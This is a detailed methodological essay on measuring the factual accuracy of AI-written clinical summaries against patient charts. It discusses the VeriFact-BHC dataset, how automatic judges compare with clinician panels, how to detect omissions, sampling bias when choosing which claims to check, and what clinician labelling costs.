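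Mistakes can also enter a record before anyone writes a note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note, on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to be carried over, with one scribe reproducing 8 of 10 and the other all 10. In one case, the interpreter left out the patient's mention of not hearing well. A clinician who compared the note with the interpreter's English would find nothing wrong, because catching the error would require understanding what the patient had said.

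Panels can also miss errors that AI-written notes have already added to the chart. Suppose a model writes "pneumonia" where the doctor only suspected it, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. The next summary can repeat the diagnosis, and a panel will find a signed note that supports it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tests whether summaries repeat such errors by inserting unsupported diagnoses into patients' records and having a model summarize the records. Some summaries repeated the inserted diagnosis. VeriFact-BHC avoids the problem because its notes date from before 2013, but panels that label current charts will increasingly check one model's text against another's.

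A clinician can sometimes tell that a chart entry is doubtful, for example when it lists heart failure but every heart scan was normal and nobody prescribed treatment for it. In the pilot review for *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a clinician judged how plausible each inserted diagnosis was for the patient and whether the record supported it. Other panels could do something similar by adding a box for "the chart may be wrong". Ticking it would not change the support verdict, but researchers could count the ticked statements separately and show them to someone who knew the patient.

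### When the chart is incomplete

Missing notes usually make true statements look unsupported, as the missing ward notes did in VeriFact-BHC. Chung and colleagues expect the same for patients new to a hospital that hasn't imported their earlier records.

Missing notes can also make false statements look true, which is harder to notice. Suppose the intensive care notes record pneumonia, but a ward doctor later decides that the patient instead had fluid on the lungs from heart failure. If the panel has only the intensive care notes, it will label "the patient had pneumonia" Supported, and even careful annotators could not detect the mistake from those notes.

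Some information never reaches the chart. In a Federal Practitioner interview carried by The Hospitalist, Columbia University researcher Maxim Topaz pointed out that AI scribes record only what people say aloud. A doctor may notice that a patient is limping and not mention it. If the doctor later added the limp to the summary from memory, a panel would have to label an accurate statement Not Addressed.

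Researchers who work inside a hospital can reduce these problems by giving annotators the ward and outpatient notes as well. They can also ask the treating doctor about a sample of the Not Addressed statements within a few days of discharge. The doctor's answers would show which statements were invented and which were true but never written down, although the doctor may misremember or defend a summary that they signed. Researchers can't ask the treating doctors about VeriFact-BHC, because the records are anonymous and the stays took place long ago.

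### Omissions

Statement labels can't measure omissions, so clinicians have to look for missing information separately, which is hard. In Bedi and colleagues' review study, clinicians highlighted important sentences in the source that the summary had left out. Without help, the three clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions, an average of 50.4%.

With CARE's flags, coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews still took about 11 minutes. The 79.0% includes omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase from 50.4% (p = 0.08). CARE's flags alone covered 56.7%, so the clinicians and the software often found different omissions.

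GPT-5 labeled which sentences counted as omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide. The three clinicians, who co-wrote the study, highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but only 15% of these matched GPT-5's labels. They were clearly not highlighting too little, and some of the omissions they "missed" were probably sentences they had read and considered unimportant.

Physicians also omit many of the things that a model omits. In the audit of emergency department drafts, the reviewers found six omissions. They then checked 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same patients, and 21 lacked the same item. According to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, this suggests that the items were not critical to safety. That is plausible, but physicians in a hurry can also all forget something important.

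Comparing a summary with a doctor's own version is not a reliable test of completeness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the visits and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Notes in the larger of the two collections had 10.7 discrepancies on average, and missing facts were the most common kind. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out much of what people say in a visit.

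Omissions are hard to find because there is no text to check. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) similarly says that a busy clinician has to look beyond a reply to a patient and apply a checklist unprompted to notice what is missing. The solution is for one clinician to read the chart and list the facts that the summary should contain before seeing the summary. The others then check whether each fact appears in it, so they answer specific questions, much like those the panel already answers, instead of searching for gaps.

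Fox and colleagues had eight versions of a language-model judge score clinical notes. The judges gave a note with a deleted fact a lower score than the complete note only 50–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts and checking each one worked better, but still flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions in one version and 36.9% in another. Clinicians may be better at finding omissions. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, two clinicians labelled every source sentence, first for importance and then for whether the summary covered it, and reached an F1 of 0.85 on omissions from hospital notes. Their F1 on hallucinations in the same summaries was only 0.44.

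The clinicians still have to agree on which facts are important enough to list. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits. A panel that reports an omission rate should therefore publish its list of facts and the rule it used to choose them.

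## Comparing an automatic judge with the panel

In the abstract of their preprint, Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact "exceeds the average clinician's ability to fact-check text" against a chart. They base this on VeriFact matching the reference labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians matched each other on at most 88.5%. The journal version gives 93.2% for VeriFact and the same 88.5% for clinicians. These figures aren't comparable. In a fairer comparison, VeriFact does worse than clinicians on atomic claims and about as well on sentences.

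### Two mismatches

The 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. The preprint has both figures for both units:

| Model-written text | VeriFact with the reference | Clinician with clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

With the units matched, VeriFact looks level with the clinicians on claims and eight points ahead on sentences. But the two columns still compare verdicts against different standards. VeriFact's verdicts are compared with a majority vote, which removes most individual mistakes. Each clinician's verdicts are compared with those of one colleague, who also makes mistakes. If a clinician finds the nurse's note about the intubation and the colleague misses it, the disagreement lowers both their scores.

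### What one clinician would score

To put clinicians on the same footing, we can estimate how often each one is right. Solving the earlier formula for pairwise agreement, A = p² + (1 − p)², for each clinician's accuracy p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 88.5% on claims implies that each clinician is right about 94% of the time, and agreement of 84.7% on sentences implies about 92%. Allowing for three verdicts instead of two changes these accuracy estimates by less than half a point. VeriFact's 88.8% on claims is therefore about five points below a clinician's estimated accuracy, and its 92.7% on sentences is about the same as a clinician's.

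The formula assumes that all clinicians are equally accurate, that all statements are equally hard, and that clinicians make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy could be below 94%.

Counting votes gives a similar answer without assuming independence. All three clinicians match the reference label on a unanimous statement, two match on a 2–1 vote, and one matches on a three-way split. The average clinician therefore matches the reference on (1 + A)/2 of statements, minus a sixth of the share that split three ways, which is at most 94.3% for claims and 92.4% for sentences.

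That count slightly favours the clinicians, because each of them helped choose the label. If mistakes were independent, a fourth clinician of the same accuracy who had no vote would match the reference on about 93% of claims and 90% of sentences. Compared with that clinician, VeriFact is four points behind on claims and almost three ahead on sentences. The lead on sentences is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for VeriFact's score runs from 91.0% to 94.2% and would probably be wider if it allowed for clustering by patient.

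### The best of 72 settings

VeriFact's scores are also the best of many attempts. For each statement, the software searches the chart for relevant facts and passes them to a language model, which gives the verdict. Chung and colleagues tried three search methods, four limits on the number of facts, and three ways of presenting them, with and without notes from earlier admissions. They chose the best of these 72 combinations using the same labels on which they report the scores.

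Choosing the settings on the same patients used to report the score probably inflated the results by less than a point, because the runners-up on sentences scored 92.4% and 92.2%. But presenting the facts in date order worked best for claims, while ordering them by relevance worked best for sentences and would have reduced the score on claims to 86.0%. A better test would choose the settings on some patients and report the score on others.

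The number of facts retrieved from the chart mattered most. With the best search method and the facts in date order, agreement on claims rose from 70.9% with five facts to 88.8% with 50, and was still rising at 50, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. The amount of information retrieved may also explain part of VeriFact's better score on sentences. To check a sentence, it retrieved whole sentences from the chart, which Chung and colleagues estimate hold about 2.2 times as much information as the same number of atomic facts.

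The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims, which could have helped or hurt its judging. If it misread a note when writing, it might misread the note the same way when judging.

### Accepting everything

For model-written claims, even the corrected comparison doesn't show how many errors the judge finds, which is the most important question. The clinicians' agreement of 88.5% and AC1 of 0.88 are possible together only if at least 90% of their verdicts on these claims were Supported. A program that labelled every claim Supported would therefore probably match more than 90% of the reference labels, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%, while finding no errors.

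VeriFact is more useful than such a program, so the example shows that overall agreement can't rank judges when errors are rare. Researchers should compare recall and precision on unsupported statements, for the judge and for individual clinicians. Chung and colleagues plot these measures for VeriFact, but their main claim rests on overall agreement. The plotted version never labelled a model-written sentence Not Addressed, so it used only two verdicts for those sentences.

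A later result on the same dataset shows that an automatic judge's performance can look different when measured on errors alone. About 8% of the claims that Liu and colleagues used for tuning were Not Supported, so random flags would have been right about 8% of the time. Their checker's confident flags were right 29% of the time but covered only 18% of the errors. These figures don't describe VeriFact, because Liu and colleagues built a different checker and counted only its confident flags.

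Scores for whole summaries show even less about individual errors. *Artificial Authority* cites a judge that rated chart summaries on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organization. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge could agree that closely with clinicians and still miss that a summary gives the wrong reason for an intubation.

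### Text written by doctors

VeriFact clearly does worse than the clinicians on doctor-written text. The last column applies the same correction as before and gives a range, because the result depends on how clinicians' mistakes are split between the wrong verdicts.

| Doctor-written text | VeriFact with the reference | Clinician with clinician | Estimated accuracy of one clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
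| Atomic claims | 64.9% | 73.3% | 84–85% |
| Sentences | 66.8% | 66.6% | 79–80% |

The uncorrected figures for sentences are almost identical, yet the estimated gap is more than 12 points.

Much of the gap comes from distinguishing between the two negative verdicts. Merging them raises VeriFact's best scores to 79.2% and 78.5%. The preprint has no merged figures for clinicians, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

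This also matters for model-written drafts, because doctors edit them. When a doctor adds something the patient said at the bedside, the draft becomes more like doctor-written text, and Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact's agreement on claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2%.

### A direct test

Nobody needs to rely on these corrections, because the dataset contains each clinician's verdicts and VeriFact's. A direct comparison would work like this:

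1. Set aside one clinician.
2. Take the statements that this clinician labelled and on which the other two clinicians agreed.
3. Count how often the clinician and the judge each match those two.
4. Repeat for all 25 clinicians, and resample whole patients to get a confidence interval for the difference.

The clinician and the judge are then scored on the same statements against the same standard, which neither helped set. The test leaves out statements on which the other two clinicians disagreed, about 12% of model-written claims and 15% of model-written sentences. These are probably among the hardest. Scores for the clinician and the judge should also be reported separately for statements that the other two clinicians rejected.

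In the August 2026 release, Chung and colleagues added verdicts from newer judges, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. There are 54 configurations in all. The documentation doesn't give their scores, but anyone with access to the dataset can calculate them. All of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores can't show how well a current frontier model would do.

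The release also includes the chart facts each judge received, so researchers can tell whether an error came from the search or from the judge. For example, if a judge accepted the claim about septic shock, they can check whether the search missed the nurse's note or the judge had the note and assessed it incorrectly.

### Leaving one physician out

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (September 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. For each of 30 hospital patients, senior physicians at Stanford chose three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Seven attending physicians then read two model-written summaries per patient and judged whether each of the 90 facts appeared in them. Their majority votes served as the reference labels.

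The researchers estimated how well one physician would do by comparing each of the seven with the majority of the other six and averaging the results. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for the summaries written with GPT-4o. The automatic judge, a jury of ten language models that decided by majority vote, had a kappa of 0.81 against all seven physicians. Kappa works reasonably well here because neither answer was rare. The jury labeled about 65% of the facts as present in those summaries.

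The researchers then tested for non-inferiority, which means checking whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a margin set in advance. They allowed the jury's kappa to be up to 0.10 lower than a physician's.

| | Summaries by GPT-4o | Summaries by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's kappa | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Jury's lead over one physician | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 95% confidence interval for the lead | −0.01 to 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.15 |

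The jury passed the test on both sets, but neither interval rules out that it was slightly worse than a physician. It passed only narrowly on the DeepSeek summaries. The paper reports P < 0.001 for that result, but the interval implies a P value of about 0.04, assuming a roughly normal distribution.

The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the physicians were compared with the majority vote of six physicians and the jury with the majority vote of seven. This probably matters little, since six voters who settle ties by tossing a coin are as accurate as five, and increasing the number of votes from five to seven adds little when the annotators are accurate. Comparing the jury with the same groups of six would remove the difference.

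A larger imbalance is that the jury had ten votes and the physician had one. The jury did better than most of its individual members, so some of its lead came from combining votes, which would help physicians too. The result supports using the jury in place of one physician, but it doesn't show that a language model judges better than a physician or that the jury could replace a panel.

The task was also much easier than chart review, because the physicians had to find a stated fact in a short summary, whereas a chart panel has to search thousands of words for evidence. The jury checked whether summaries contradicted key facts too, but the comparison with the seven physicians covered only whether facts were present. Thirty patients from one hospital service are too few to show how the jury would perform elsewhere.

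### The same judge measured two ways

A study outside chart review shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. GPT-4o rated the same conversations with the same instructions. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

| Comparison | Alpha |
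|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with the psychologist in each group | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o and the three clinicians as four equal raters | 0.76 |

GPT-4o seems to match the consensus better than the clinicians do. Adding it as a fourth rater slightly lowers the group's agreement, which suggests that it agreed with individual clinicians a little less than they agreed with each other. None of these differences is large compared with the confidence intervals.

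When the clinicians split 2–1, the psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of 113 cases, so the psychologists' ratings were already close to the consensus. The 0.80 is therefore not a clear counterexample, even though the psychologist is only one person.

Bentley and colleagues also checked whether a model favours its own text. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed best with the clinicians on conversations in which it was also the chatbot (0.92, compared with 0.71 for Gemini 3). But the other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed best with each other on the GPT-4o conversations, so these may have been easier to rate.

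### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A judge that is only as accurate as a clinician should match the panel's majority label more often than clinicians agree with each other. Suppose the judge and the clinicians are each right on 94% of model-written claims. The judge would then match the majority label about 93% of the time, well above the clinicians' 88.5% agreement with each other. A perfect judge would match it about 99% of the time. Agreement between annotators is therefore not the highest score that software could reach, though researchers often treat it that way, and a judge that scores 92.7% where clinicians agree on 84.7% is not necessarily better than a clinician.

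Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, traced how widely biomedical text processing assumed that agreement between annotators limits machine performance, and cited published systems that had exceeded that limit. Using simulations, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy. A model trained on many people's labels can learn what they have in common and average out their individual errors.

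It can't average out a mistake that most of them make, and will probably learn to make it too.

### Errors in the reference labels

Mistakes in the reference labels put a different kind of limit on a judge's score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are real errors. The panel's labels catch 30 of them, miss 20, and wrongly reject 10 sound statements. A perfect judge flags all 50 errors:

| | Perfect judge | Judge that copies the panel |
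|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with the labels | 97% | 100% |
| Apparent precision | 60% | 100% |
| Apparent recall | 75% | 100% |
| Real errors found | 50 | 30 |

Overall agreement barely changes, but the most important measures are badly wrong and make the worse judge look better. The same thing happened, more extremely, when Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against unanimous readings that had missed most errors.

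Testing judges only on unanimous statements doesn't fully solve this. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) distinguishes easy items, which annotators label reliably, from hard ones, on which they may be guessing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are hard, and three clinicians guess at random between two verdicts on each of those. They will be unanimous on about 25 of the hard statements and wrong on about half of those. That leaves 12 or 13 wrong labels among 925 unanimous statements, an error rate of only 1.4%. But if two good judges differ mainly on hard statements, those wrong labels could determine which one scores higher.

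*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) describes a more labor-intensive remedy. The researchers wanted to know whether automatic fact-checkers find the errors that clinicians find. Annotators of the MedExpert dataset had often disagreed, so the researchers built a smaller set of higher-quality labels from it. This makes sense for measuring recall, provided that the smaller set keeps the hard statements, because dropping every disputed item would make the test too easy even though the labels would be cleaner.

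### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a general version of the leave-one-out comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It asks whether a model could take the place of one member of a panel. The panel needs at least three people, and the test works as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest of the panel. A tie counts in favour of both.
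3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and the share on which the annotator did.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test scores the model and the annotator against the same standard, which removes the mismatch in VeriFact's headline result. It also compares the model with each annotator separately, so one careless annotator can't make the whole panel easier to match.

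The allowance needs care, however, because it can let a program pass without finding any errors. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, because experts are expensive. Suppose a program accepts all of 1,000 statements, 50 of which are errors. With three clinicians, it does worse than the one set aside only when all three object to a statement, which would happen on about 5% of statements at most. The program's share is therefore at least about 95% and the clinician's is at most 100%, so the gap is at most about 0.05, well within the allowance.

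Calderon and colleagues discuss adjustments for unbalanced labels, and a chart panel would need one. The simplest approach is to run the test separately on statements that the rest of the panel rejected and those it accepted. The program would then fail on the rejected statements. Researchers should also choose the allowance before they see the results and justify it by the harm a missed error could do as well as by the savings.

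### Choosing test statements by the judge's verdict

When errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so researchers may have the panel label statements that the judge has flagged. This is efficient, but it can make the judge's recall look far better than it is.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 language models answer clinical questions and support each claim with word-for-word quotes from treatment guidelines. A judge, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, decided whether the quotes supported the claim. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. They had chosen the pairs by those verdicts:

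| Judge's verdict | Pairs in the sample | Share of the sample | Share of all 7,049 verdicts | Confirmed by each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 43% | 55% | 30 and 30 |
| Partially supported | 30 | 43% | 43% | 26 and 25 |
| Neither | 10 | 14% | 1.7% | 8 and 7 |

The judge agreed with the two annotators on 91.4% and 88.6% of pairs, respectively, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.85. These figures reflect the sample's mix of verdicts. Weighting each verdict category by its share of all verdicts raises agreement to about 94% and 92%, so the sampling made the judge look slightly worse overall.

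Recall is the bigger problem. The judge labeled as "neither" all 8 pairs that one annotator put in that category, so its recall in the sample was 100%. But the other 60 pairs in the sample stand for 6,929 verdicts. If only 1% of those should have been "neither", the judge missed about 69 cases and correctly found about 96, for a recall of 58%. A sample of 60 would contain none of the missed cases more than half the time.

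A chart judge accepts most statements, so checking equal numbers of flagged and accepted statements can overstate the share of errors it catches. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 statements, and 35 of the flags are correct. It accepts the other 950, of which 38 are errors. Researchers check all 50 flagged statements and a random 50 of the accepted ones, where they find 2 errors. The judge caught 35 of the 37 errors in their sample (95%), but only 35 of the 73 in the whole set (48%).

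The researchers can correct this by counting each accepted statement in the sample 19 times, but the estimate would rest on only 2 errors, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 88%. Choosing statements by the clinicians' labels instead gives a fair estimate of recall against those labels, but distorts precision unless the researchers weight the results.

A disagreement about how much support a claim needs can also go unnoticed in a small sample. Zhang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other judges. For the model Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of claims rated fully supported was 73.5% with DeepSeek's judge, 67.6% with GPT-5 mini and 53.6% with Grok 4.3. If the researchers can collect more human labels, they should use some of them on claims where the judges disagree, because those labels would show which of the three rates is closest to the truth.

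## What the labels cost and how to spend a limited budget

More labels from clinicians would ease many of the problems described so far, but VeriFact-BHC took 1,618 hours of clinicians' time for 100 patients. Few hospitals could spend that much time checking one tool. With a smaller budget, they have to choose between covering more patients and labelling each patient's text more carefully.

### VeriFact's hours

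Dividing up the total that Chung and colleagues report gives figures that other projects can plan with:

| Unit | Clinician time |
|---|---|
| One patient, all three annotators | 16.2 hours |
| One patient, one annotator | 5.4 hours |
| One annotator's 12 patients | 65 hours |
| One statement, three verdicts | 7.3 minutes |
| One verdict | 2.4 minutes |

These hours cover the first three verdicts on each of 13,290 statements. Two further clinicians then gave 956 verdicts on the three-way splits. That would take 39 hours at the average speed, but it probably took longer because they had only a few statements to judge for each chart they searched. The total also leaves out their discussions, the review of whether statements were valid assertions, and the work of building the labelling screen and preparing the chart PDFs. A project that trains its annotators also has to add the training time.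 However, the labelling software's timer may have counted some breaks if annotators left a statement open on the screen.

### What an hour costs

At an illustrative $100 an hour, 1,618 hours would cost $161,800, or about $12 per statement. The annotators were study authors, so the actual cost was probably much lower.

Published rates vary widely. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared language models with physicians on triage, paid American physicians $200 an hour and others $125 through Centaur Labs, a commercial labelling company. In Japan, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) paid physicians about 860,000 yen to create and review 80 test cases, or roughly 11,000 yen an hour at the planned one hour per case. The project's calls to commercial language models cost $60 in total.

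At the cheap end, *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) hired five medical experts on the freelance site Upwork for $22 to $35 an hour. They took about 20 minutes to check each medical claim, and the whole study cost $1,432.20. But recruitment took four weeks, during which the researchers received 117 proposals and tested 19 candidates. Hospitals also can't easily give freelancers access to identifiable charts, so they will usually have to use their own staff.

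VeriFact's labels would cost about $36,000 at the lowest of these dollar rates and $324,000 at the highest.

### Why long charts cost more than long lists

Verdicts take an average of 2.4 minutes each, but halving the number of statements would cut the cost by less than half, because every annotator has to learn the chart first.

VeriFact annotators averaged 5.4 hours to label 133 statements. If they spent 40 minutes of that reading a typical chart of 9,000 words, each verdict took about 2.1 minutes, much of it presumably spent searching the chart. At that rate, labelling the 28 claims in a typical model-written summary would take about 100 minutes, with 40 for reading and 60 for the verdicts. Doubling the number of claims would add 60 minutes. Doubling the length of the chart would add 40 minutes of reading and, if slower searches also doubled the time per verdict, another 60 minutes.

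Checking related statements also involves looking up some of the same facts. About 31% of the statements in VeriFact-BHC are sentences, taken from the same text as the atomic claims. Dropping the sentences would have saved less than 31% of the hours, because annotators would still have had to look up the same facts for the atomic claims.

Chart length varies a lot between patients. The middle half of VeriFact's patients had between 16 and 47 notes, and a chart that includes ward and clinic notes could be far longer. A hospital should time its annotators on a few of its own charts before deciding how many patients to include.

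### Why labels go out of date

Each label applies to one statement and one chart, so clinicians have to label a summary again if it is split into different statements. The splits can differ a lot between language models. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* cites a finding that some models extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others.

A new summarizer also writes new claims, which the existing labels don't cover. Those labels are still useful for testing automatic judges, but a judge that catches an older model's errors may miss a newer model's subtler ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to assume that one set of human labels can calibrate a judge for several models. A hospital whose supplier updates the model twice a year should budget for some new labels each time.

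### How many statements a rare error needs

If p is the true error rate and d is the acceptable margin on either side, the number of independently drawn statements needed for a 95% confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose the true error rate is 1.5%, close to the 1.47% in the CREOLA study, and the hospital wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point. It would need to label n = 3.84 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.005², or about 2,270 statements, of which only about 34 would be errors.

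To allow for the clustering of statements by patient, researchers multiply n by the design effect

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of statements per patient and ρ is the correlation between statements about the same patient.

| Claims per patient | ρ | Design effect | Claims needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 1.00 | 2,270 | 82 |
| 28 | 0.02 | 1.54 | 3,500 | 125 |
| 28 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 5,340 | 191 |
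| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 3,290 | 330 |

Labelling only ten claims per patient means fewer claims but 139 more charts. At the reading times above, one annotator would need about 340 hours for the last row and 320 for the row before it, so there is little reason to label only part of a summary.

Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no errors. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual review of 187 claims made by Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about a patient's chart. The review found no fabricated content. That is encouraging, but if 1.5% of Scout's claims were fabricated, a random sample of 187 would still contain none about 6% of the time. The upper 95% confidence limit on the fabrication rate is 1.6%, and clustering among the claims would raise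 it. Staff completed more than 80,000 tasks with Scout in 11 months, so even a rate well below that limit could mean many fabricated claims.

### Fewer patients or fewer verdicts

Halving the number of patients halves the cost and makes the confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide. It introduces no bias if the hospital draws the patients at random. Choosing short charts to save time would probably make the tool look better than it is, because long stays give a model more to compress and more chances to mix up events.

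Reducing the number of verdicts saves less time than it seems to. The table is for a summary with 28 claims and uses the same 40 minutes of reading and 2.1 minutes per verdict.

| Design | Verdicts per patient | Clinician time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators on every claim | 84 | 300 minutes |
| Three annotators on half the claims, one on the easier half | 56 | 240 minutes |
| Two annotators, and a third only after a split | 59 | 245 minutes |

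Using one annotator for easy claims cuts the number of verdicts by a third but the labeling time by only a fifth. It also brings back the bias of single labels. If the annotator wrongly rejected 1% of supported claims, a true error rate of 1.5% would look like 2.5%. A single annotator can also miss errors in claims that seem easy to check, such as a diagnosis copied from an outdated note. Researchers can measure both problems by giving a random share of the easy claims to all three annotators.

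Calling in a third annotator only when the first two disagree adds no bias compared with a majority vote of three. But if annotators disagreed as often as VeriFact's clinicians did on model-written claims, the third would still have to read a whole chart to judge about three claims. Reading only the passages that the first two recorded would bring the saving close to one-third, but the third annotator might miss a note that both of the others overlooked.

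### Letting a model choose what clinicians check

A model can read every summary and pick out suspicious claims for clinicians to check. Clinicians then find more errors per hour, but the claims they check no longer represent all the claims. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to verification bias, a term from research on diagnostic tests, where doctors often confirm the diagnosis only in patients who look ill.

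Suppose a tool has written 2,800 claims about 100 patients, and a checker flags 140 of them. Clinicians review all 140 and confirm 28 errors. They also review a random 266 of the 2,660 unflagged claims and find 2 more. Each unflagged claim had a one-in-ten chance of review, so each error among them stands for ten:

(28 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 2,800 = 48 / 2,800 = 1.7%

Counting only the confirmed flags would give 1.0%, and dividing all 30 errors by the 406 claims reviewed would give 7.4%. In general, researchers divide each error by the probability that its claim was sampled, add the results, and divide by the total number of claims. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on this principle that Pinterest runs daily to estimate how often users see forbidden content.

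Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Two errors in 266 claims are compatible with about 2 to 72 errors among the 2,660, so the overall rate could be between 1.1% and 3.6%, before allowing for clustering. The standard error is only about a fifth smaller than for a random sample of 406 claims. Sorting helps much more with finding errors to fix, because the random sample would have contained about 7 errors instead of 30.

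*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) applied this kind of weighting to a system that checks model-written answers against heart-disease guidelines. An expert reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second judge had disputed. Of these, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the claims chosen at random. Weighting lowered the estimated error rate from 5% to 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 errors among 14,274 accepted claims. People also have to check the claims that the system rejects, since only 45–51% of them were actual hallucinations.

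Reviewers should not spend nearly all their time on flagged claims, because the unflagged group is so large that even a low rate of missed errors there can account for most of the total. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a simple method: group items by the judge's score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and weight the human results by group size. Using the judge's scores to correct the estimate further reduced the mean squared error by only 1–5% in their main tests. Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it made the estimate worse when the judge was confident about items on which human verdicts varied. When errors are very rare, though, proportional sampling finds few of them, so some extra sampling of flagged claims is still reasonable.

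For charts, sorting is also limited because a clinician has to learn the chart even to check a few claims. Checking four claims per patient instead of 28 cuts the time from about 100 minutes to 50, not to the 14 minutes that a proportional cut would give.

Some researchers go further and let the judge label everything, then correct the total for its mistakes. If the judge catches a share r of errors and wrongly flags a share f of sound claims, the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) amounts to

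true error rate = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge flags 4% of all claims, including 70% of the erroneous ones (r) and 3% of the sound ones (f). The corrected error rate is then 1.5%. If f is really 2.5%, the corrected rate is 2.2%, and if f is 3.5%, it is 0.8%. Estimating f to within half a percentage point would take human labels on about 4,470 independently drawn sound claims, nearly twice as many as would be needed to measure the error rate directly.

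Choi and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated checks of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge. Correcting the judge's results needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample in only 6 pairings, and never on questions with images.

### Key facts that outlast a model

Clinicians can instead spend their time on reusable material, such as MedFactEval's three key facts per patient. Once clinicians had chosen these facts, the jury of language models could compare many models and ways of prompting them without more work from the clinicians. By the jury's count, for example, a multi-step workflow raised the share of key facts included in GPT-4o's summaries from 48% to 65%.

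This approach measures something different from a support panel, since a summary can contain all three facts and also include an invented one. The choice of facts also introduces bias. The physicians took them from the original discharge summary, so they were unlikely to choose anything its author had forgotten. They could also start from facts that a language model suggested, which risks anchoring their choices.

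In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for scoring notes drafted by Hyperscribe, a tool from Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. Each rubric listed what a good note about a particular visit should contain. The work took 919 clinician hours over five months. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and the researchers used 1,646 of them. That works out to about 34 minutes of clinician time per rubric used, or $56 at the study's rate of $100 an hour. An automatic scorer then applied the 1,646 rubrics to seven versions of the tool.

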